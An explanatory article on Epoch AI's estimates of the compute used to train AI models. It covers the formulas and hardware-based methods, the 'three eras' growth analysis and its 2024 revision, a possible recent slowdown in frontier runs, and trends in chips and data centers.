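# Epoch AI's research on compute trends and the three eras of machine learning

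## How Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train a model

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute that studies how fast artificial intelligence is developing and what drives it. Jaime Sevilla and other researchers founded it in 2021, and one of its main funders has been the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI publishes free datasets on AI models, chips, data centers and companies. Its best-known work measures how much computation developers use to train AI models and how quickly that amount grows. Its model database began as the data for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Sevilla and five co-authors that divided the history of machine learning into three periods by the growth of training computation.

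A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The unit for counting this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, excluding failed runs and experiments. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures a chip's speed.

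One reason to measure training compute, rather than something closer to what a model can do, is that it allows comparisons across the whole history of the field. No common test exists for a learning machine from the 1950s and a modern chatbot, but researchers can count the arithmetic used to train each. Compute also tracks performance reasonably well. Within one family of models, researchers can fit curves called scaling laws that predict test scores from training compute. Training also requires chips, electricity and money, which outsiders can partly observe.

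Growth in compute is usually stated as a doubling time, meaning how long a quantity that grows at a constant rate takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

Compute that doubles every six months grows 4x a year (2^2), while compute that doubles every two years grows only about 1.4x a year. Growth of 5x a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 5.2 months. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000x at 4x a year and about 3,100x at 5x a year.

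### Counting the operations

When a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it has two main methods, both from a 2018 study by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI. One estimates compute from the model's design, and the other from the chips used to train it.

For a language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the count of operations comes down to a short formula:

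training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its database documentation, explains the factor of 6 in two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying each parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much arithmetic because the computer must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the signals passing between layers. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. If the developer trains the model on the same data more than once, the token count includes every repetition.

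A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so Epoch AI counts only the parameters used for each token. Training a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token would take 6 × 50 billion FLOP per token. Someone who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of eight.

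The short formula is an approximation even for dense models, as one of Epoch AI's worked examples shows. The example is the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which today's language models build. Epoch AI adds up the arithmetic layer by layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying these two figures, and then multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, gives about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, with the paper's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in a lookup table that turns tokens into numbers. The formula counts 6 FLOP per token for each of them, although a lookup takes almost no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters,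 the table is a tiny share of the total, so this error mostly disappears.

### Working from the chips

The other method ignores the design of the model and asks how much arithmetic the hardware did:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%. When a developer gives no figure, Epoch AI uses one from comparable models of the same period.

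ImageGPT's developer reported that training the largest version of the 2020 image model took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days, with the work spread over many chips. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that speed by 2,500 days, 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The utilization and the number format are guesses, since the developer stated neither. The format matters because chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits.

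Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, allows a direct comparison, because Meta disclosed enough for both calculations. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, gives the inputs:

| | Operation counting | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, one pass over the data | 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 40% utilization |
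| Result | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

The results are within 9% of each other. Assuming a utilization of 43.5% instead of 40% would make them equal, so the assumed utilization may well account for the whole difference.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because hardware estimates usually depend on an assumed utilization. Actual utilization figures are scarce, which supports that choice. Of the 3,731 models in the database, only 63 have a value for the more useful measure, which counts only the arithmetic that contributes to training. Another 25 have a looser measure recorded, which counts everything the chip does, including work it repeats to save memory.

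### The database

Of those 3,731 models, 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. To enter the database, a model must be reliably documented, include a component that learns, and have been trained, which excludes purely theoretical designs, even influential ones.

Most analyses of trends use a smaller set of notable models, of which there are 1,128. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

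- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical significance, or comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

The definitions differ somewhat across Epoch AI's pages. Its main database page sets the citation threshold at 1,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, but the guide to the fields uses the five largest. Anyone reproducing a published trend has to check which rule applied at the time.

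Coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after, and the staff found the early ones mainly in textbooks and reviews rather than through a systematic search. Textbooks tend to cover successful models, so the early record probably overrepresents those. Epoch AI describes its coverage as best for language and vision models since 2018 and weaker in specialized areas such as audio. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, the database usually includes only the one trained with the most compute.

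Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further for particular tasks. Much of this later work is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Epoch AI defines the training compute field as pretraining plus fine-tuning and keeps a separate column for fine-tuning compute, which it has filled in for only 260 models. A copy of the database on the data-sharing site DataHub also has a field for post-training compute. The training compute field is thus meant to cover every stage, but an estimate can include only what somebody has disclosed. If a company reports only a model's parameters and pretraining tokens, the 6 × parameters × tokens formula misses the reinforcement learning. That omission was minor when the later stages were brief, but it grows as companies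 use more compute for them.

Each entry also has a confidence label. "Confident" means that Epoch AI is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 31. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is the difference between training a mid-sized model and a training run several times larger than any known.

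### When a company discloses nothing

Leading developers now rarely publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or chip-hours for their best models. Epoch AI can sometimes estimate training compute from secondhand reports. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it used press accounts of the hardware and training time, and labeled the result speculative. It also labels its GPT-5 estimate, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative.

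When even less information is available, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known. It then uses these curves to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's scores. To check the method, it leaves out some of the scores and tests whether the estimates are still reliable. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

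This method can mislead because test scores depend on the quality of the training methods as well as the amount of compute. If a company can get the same performance from a third of the compute, curves fitted to less efficient models will give an estimate three times the true figure. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it fitted them only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But nobody outside a company knows how efficient its unpublished methods are, so the adjustment is itself a guess. Studies of how compute affects benchmark scores must also exclude estimates made this way, because using them would be circular. Epoch AI marks these entries so that researchers can remove them.

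### Where estimates go wrong

Utilization is the value Epoch AI most often has to assume, but it is rarely the largest source of error. If the true value lies between 30% and 50%, the estimate can be off by a factor of 1.7 at most. If Epoch AI had assumed 10% for ImageGPT, though, its estimate would have been a third of the figure it recorded. Guesses about the hardware can cause larger errors. When a paper does not name the chip, Epoch AI may infer it from the developer and the year, for instance by assuming that Google used the current generation of its own chips. Uncertainty can remain even when the chip is known. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports training on a single V100 for a week. It does not state the number format or whether training used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic, and Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4.

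Such estimates are hard for outsiders to check, as Anthropic's models show. In early 2025, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written about its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (Willison, 2025).

That cost is consistent with amounts of compute that differ by a factor of 13. Forty million dollars at $4 an hour buys 10 million hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, this comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Eighty million dollars at $2 an hour buys 40 million hours, which comes to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed. Both sums could loosely be called "a few tens of millions". Epoch AI estimates that the model used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP,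 with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed this to algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use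 so much of it.

Kaplan wrote "most", which allows for exceptions. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. According to the same thread, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which makes the claim stronger than one about pretraining alone.

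The criticism applies less clearly to Epoch AI. Its estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all well under 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, was 1.5 × 10^26, which it labeled speculative. That figure now looks high, since it would mean that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than Claude Opus 4. This is possible if methods improved quickly enough, and the margin of error for speculative estimates extends far below 10^26 in any case. Kaplan's statement covers only models from 2026, and Epoch AI has published no estimate for most of the leading models of that period.

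Other outsiders did publish guesses, and Nesov's shows how errors compound. He had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the announcement, he revised these to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula then gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the old total. Neither input changed by more than a factor of 2, but he had calculated the number of tokens from the number of parameters, so the error in the parameter count entered the calculation twice.

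### The case for publishing the numbers

Companies could settle most of these questions by releasing figures they already have. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) argues that companies should be required to release them. Bachler wrote it with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina at Our World in Data, which publishes research and statistics on global problems. They explain that AI has improved through both more compute and better methods, which they call know-how. Compute is limited physically and politically, because few factories make advanced chips, and new power plants and grid connections take years. Know-how faces no such bottlenecks. If it accounts for most of the recent progress, capabilities could keep rising quickly even when the supply of chips and power does not, and governments would have little time to react. Without compute figures for the leading models,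 nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can tell how much compute and know-how have each contributed.

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) notes that half of the models have no compute estimate. Most of these are frontier models, including almost every leading model of the past year. No developer reported a figure for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline. She argues that reporting on security incidents or risk testing may take time to set up, but companies could publish training compute immediately because regulators already require them to track it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

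Kaplan's statement can be read as support for this argument. It gave only an upper limit for most of one company's models, with no figure for any individual model, yet Nesov cut his estimate by about three quarters because of it.

One reader of Ritchie's article, Kevin Lacker, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, so their figures would not be comparable, and that an operation on an older chip is not worth the same as one on a newer chip. The disclosure rule could solve the first problem fairly simply by setting the counting conventions. Epoch AI already does this for its own entries, counting a combined multiply-and-add as two operations and giving no extra weight to higher-precision arithmetic. The rule would also have to specify whether the total includes reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier model the new one builds on. To address the second problem, companies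 could report the chip and the number format next to the total, and researchers could make their own adjustments.

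## Measuring growth, from the three eras of 2022 to the present rate

OpenAI's 2018 study *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which supplied Epoch AI's two estimation methods, also produced the first well-known growth rate. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of about 15 systems, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) popular. By the time of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017, the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. The sample was small, and they had picked results that used a lot of compute for their time. An addendum later extended the data back to 1959 and found that, before 2012, compute doubled about every two years. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the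 number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the fast trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Compute for the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

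### Fitting the three trends

A larger dataset made it possible to reconcile the two findings. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 "milestone" models from 1952 to 2022, using an early version of Epoch AI's notability criteria. For each period they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log10(compute) = a + b × year

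With a slope of b, compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year and doubles every 12 × log10(2) / b months, or about 3.6 / b. A slope of 0.63, for example, corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" used a bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals. It drew 1,000 random samples from the models, allowing the same model to appear more than once in a sample, and fitted a line to each sample. It also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, because the paper's two estimation methods had disagreed by about that much on the models used to compare them. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. This procedure accounts for errors that vary randomly between models, but it would miss a bias that grows over time, such as a tendency to overestimate recent models.

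Before fitting, they dropped five models that used far less compute than others of their time, often from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They then split the models after 2015 into a "large-scale" group and a "regular-scale" group. The yearly growth rates below follow from their doubling times:

| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
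| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all scales | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x (1.3x to 1.6x) |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular-scale | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x (2.5x to 6.9x) |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | 16, large-scale | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x (1.6x to 2.9x) |

Sevilla and colleagues called these periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. The last two overlap because regular-scale models continued on their earlier growth trend after 2015.

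The paper's tables contain some mistakes. The summary table has the regular-scale trend ending at 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but compute that starts at 7 × 10^14 and doubles every 5.7 months for 12 years reaches about 3 × 10^22. A more detailed table has 2 × 10^22, along with a narrower doubling-time interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months for 77 models. The number of large-scale models is 16, 19 or 20, depending on the table. These mistakes don't change the central estimates much.

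The 2010 boundary is also a choice, though it has little effect on the result. Many accounts start deep learning with AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then. The doubling time afterward is 5.6 or 5.7 months, depending on which date is used. The early trend rests on 19 models spread over almost six decades, but the change of pace is large enough to show up with any reasonable choice of date.

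### Explaining the two earlier results

Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months from the 31 models in their data between AlexNet and December 2017. Their data therefore support the 2018 result for its own period, and the disagreement comes from what happened afterward. One possibility is that a single trend slowed after 2017. They favored the explanation that a few companies began spending far more on flagship projects around 2015, and that Amodei and Hernandez had mixed these projects with ordinary ones. Adding some very large models at the end of a short period makes the fitted line steeper.

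The published figures give some support to the idea of mixing. The line through all models up to December 2017 ends at 10^21 FLOP, while the line through later models begins at 5 × 10^19, about 20 times lower. A few huge game-playing systems probably pulled up the end of the earlier line, since compute budgets did not fall by a factor of 20 that month. Leaving out the large-scale models reduces the gap to about a factor of 5.

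The stall Lyzhov described has a similar explanation. AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other models of 2017 that the record barely moved for years, while compute for models below the record kept growing at the old rate. Lyzhov was right about the record, but comparing two record-holders is a poor way to measure growth in the field.

### Testing the third era

This account depends on the large-scale models being a separate group, and Sevilla and colleagues first picked that group by eye. They then looked for a statistical rule that would reproduce their choice. For each model they calculated

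Z = (log compute − average log compute of models from around the same time) / standard deviation of those models

and found that a cutoff of Z ≥ 0.76, applied to models from 2016 onward, gave roughly the group they had in mind.

The researchers described their original decision as intuitive and the rule as a justification after the fact, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. They also named 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably be placed on either side, a large number given that the group has only 16 to 20 members. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, calls the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions".

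"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" includes a check with different cutoffs, added in response to a reader's criticism. Lowering the Z-score cutoff from 0.76 to 0.54 enlarges the large-scale group from 20 models to 32, but its doubling time rises only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. For regular-scale models, the doubling time rises from 6.0 to 6.7 months. The growth rates are therefore fairly robust to the choice of cutoff. But the check only moves the line between two assumed groups, and any cutoff will produce a group of large models, whether or not they have anything else in common. If the models followed a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% would have a Z-score above 0.76. In the data from 2016 to 2022 the share was 24% (20 of 83), so the count alone is little evidence of a second group.

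Better evidence comes from models that set a new record for training compute. Excluding AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, the doubling time for these models was 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and 7.5 months afterward, with a jump around September 2015. This supports a sudden rise in budgets, but not slower growth after it. However, the fits use only seven and nine models, and Sevilla and colleagues warned against relying on records because outliers dominate them.

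"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also cites cost as evidence that a new class of large-scale projects began around 2015. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, far more than earlier spending would have suggested. GPT-3, three years later, was estimated to cost about $4.6 million. If a new class of projects did begin in 2015, its most expensive project came near the start, which may be one reason the large-scale trend looks so slow.

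### The 2024 update

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. The new analysis replaced the Z cutoff with the top-ten definition of frontier models, which is simpler and less sensitive to outliers.

The training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), and that of frontier models grew 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x). The exact number of models in the top group hardly matters, since any number from 5 to 20 gives between 5.2x and 5.4x. The type of definition matters more, since the old cutoff would have given 3.7x a year for large-scale models with the same data.

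Frontier growth was not steady over the whole period. Epoch AI found that a line with a bend in it fits better than a straight one, and that growth slowed to 4.2x a year after about 2018. This excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. If they are included, the same kind of line gives 3.3x. The analysis also tried a line that may jump as well as bend, and this changes the recent rate again:

| Recent growth of frontier models | Without the two AlphaGo models | With them |
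|---|---|---|
| Line that bends | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Line that may also jump | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

Epoch AI compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. The line that only bends scores slightly better when the AlphaGo models are excluded, but the line that may also jump scores better when they are included, so the 3.3x figure comes from the weaker of the two fits. Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x a year as a summary, which seems fair.

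Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo models because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which made them unlike other machine learning systems of the time. That reason has weakened as reinforcement learning, which also generates its own training data, has taken up more of the compute used for language models.

The update keeps the 2010 boundary but removes most of the case for a third era. In the 2022 paper, the largest models formed a new trend that began in 2015, with compute growing at about half the rate of the rest. With the top-ten definition, compute for frontier models grew faster than for the field until about 2018 and at roughly the same rate afterward. For notable models as a whole, no other pattern fits reliably better than steady exponential growth since 2010. The years around 2016 therefore look like the end of a period of fast frontier growth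 rather than the start of a slow era. Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that early deep learning had used only a small part of the available hardware, and that growth became harder once training runs needed large dedicated clusters.

The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024. These models started small and caught up with the largest models in other areas around 2020. After that, the training compute of the top ten language models grew about 5x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

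### Extrapolating from GPT-3

As a check on its summary rate, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020, and calculated how large later models should have been. GPT-4 followed about 2.8 years later. At 4x a year, the expected compute is 3 × 10^23 × 4^2.8, or about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra and extends it to xAI's Grok 4:

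| Model | Release | Expected at 4x a year | Expected at 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

All three estimates lie between the two projections. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra this is weak evidence, because both models were in the data that produced the 4x to 5x range. Epoch AI therefore also made a projection using only data up to June 2020, which gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. At those rates, a model released in December 2023 would have used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini Ultra falls inside that range, but so would a model trained with five times as much compute.

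Grok 4 is a better test because it came out more than a year after the update. Its estimated compute implies growth of 4.3x a year from GPT-3, close to the rate Epoch AI had found for frontier models since 2018. In a separate analysis of frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2x a year, but this isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same database.

### The present rate and the largest known run

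Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This is a little higher than the 4.3x a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, partly because most language models were still catching up with GPT-3 when the trend begins.

The figure may also describe a period that ended some time ago. According to the same page, the trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that rise takes 5.7 years and would end around the end of 2025. By November 2026, the trend would have risen about 60,000-fold.

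Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, and no developer appears to have documented a larger one by early December, 17 months after Grok 4's release. At a growth rate of 4x to 5x a year, the largest run should by now have reached between 3.6 × 10^27 and 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, seven to ten times the size of Grok 4. If no such run exists, growth has slowed sharply. The record rose tenfold in the 19 months between Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, or 4.3x a year. Spread over the three years from Gemini Ultra to December 2026, the same rise is only 2.2x a year.

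Lyzhov's experience is a reason for caution, since the record had been flat for more than 17 months before growth resumed. In 2021, however, outsiders could estimate the compute of most large models from published papers, so the lack of a new record probably meant that nobody had trained a larger model. Leading developers now publish too little for outsiders to infer this.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that companies have chosen smaller runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each new GPT model used to take about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifteenth as much. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released earlier in 2025, had disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst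 at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Anthropic's own figures are stronger evidence because they come from the developer. Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. These figures also cast doubt on Epoch AI's earlier extrapolation of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, since a leading developer is mostly staying below that threshold. The first model above it in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025.

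The hardware for a larger run exists. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, these runs total 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost three times Grok 4. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. A run on the 4x trend is therefore possible, but it would occupy one of the world's largest data centers for several months and leave little room for other work there. Compute spending is also growing, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but that money also pays for experiments and for serving users.

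Another clue is the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI has released. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could cause such a drop, but so could better training methods, and the loss figures alone cannot separate the two.

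The evidence for a real slowdown is fairly good for Anthropic's released models and weaker for OpenAI's. There is little evidence about xAI or about unreleased models. In the LessWrong thread on Kaplan's statement, Vladimir Nesov guessed that a large Anthropic pretraining run delayed until January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be triple the known record, but less than half the amount implied for that month by growth of 4x a year since Grok 4.

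## Tracing the growth to chips, data centers and money, and projecting it to 2030

Whether training runs can return to growth of 4x to 5x a year depends on what produced that growth. In the hardware formula, training compute is the product of four quantities (number of chips, speed per chip, length of run and utilization), so their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of them, using frontier models released since 2018:

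| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

Because the rates multiply, Epoch AI compared their logarithms, which can be added. By that measure, using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer training runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

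The three rates multiply to only 3.65x a year, while training compute grew 4.17x. Missing data is a likelier cause of the gap than rising utilization. Developers don't disclose the same facts about every model, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x. Utilization grew about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with an estimate. Including that growth would raise 3.65x to 4.0x, but it would also raise 4.27x to 4.7x, which is further from 4.17x.

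### Chips

Developers care about speed per dollar as well as speed per chip. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) compared 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 1.3x a year. For the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 1.4x a year.

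Nvidia's flagship chips seem to have improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit speed and dividing by the speed of an H100. Based on the prices in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, one H100-equivalent cost about $38,000 with the A100 of 2020, $25,000 with the H100 and $17,000 with the B300 of 2025. Capacity per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 2.2 in five years, or about 1.2x a year. Google pays only about $5,000 for the same capacity in its TPU v7 chips, so Nvidia's prices probably reflect its market position as well as its manufacturing costs.

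Two studies examined how far chips can improve before they reach physical limits. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all past gains in GPU speed. Assuming that transistors stop shrinking at roughly the size of a silicon atom, they predicted that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 already reaches about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in that format. However, the prediction covers only 32-bit arithmetic, which AI training no longer relies on. With 8-bit numbers, the same H100 is almost 30 times as fast. Gains from shorter formats are also limited, because developers can halve 8 bits only a few more times.

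*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the best possible conventional chip would be about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of the time, given the energy lost by switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, GPUs for machine learning became about 1.28x more efficient each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take more than 21 years, so chips would not reach this limit until well after 2030.

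### Clusters and data centers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, or large clusters of AI chips, built between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6x a year. Epoch AI found that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. If these trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have about two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. The dataset covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so it is better evidence about the largest systems than about total capacity.

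In November 2025, Epoch AI launched a tracker that follows individual data centers as companies build them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how staff find sites through news reports and satellite images, then look for permits, which often list backup generators. They also count the cooling units and fans visible from above, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Their formula is

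IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the power available to the computers themselves. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave a water flow that corresponds to almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch AI estimates a data center's computing capacity by dividing its power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power. If all its chips are Amazon's Trainium2, each needs about 870 watts (500 for the chip, times 1.74 to include the other equipment), so the site can hold 1.19 million of them. At 0.67 H100-equivalents per chip, its capacity is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 818,000 listed in the tracker.

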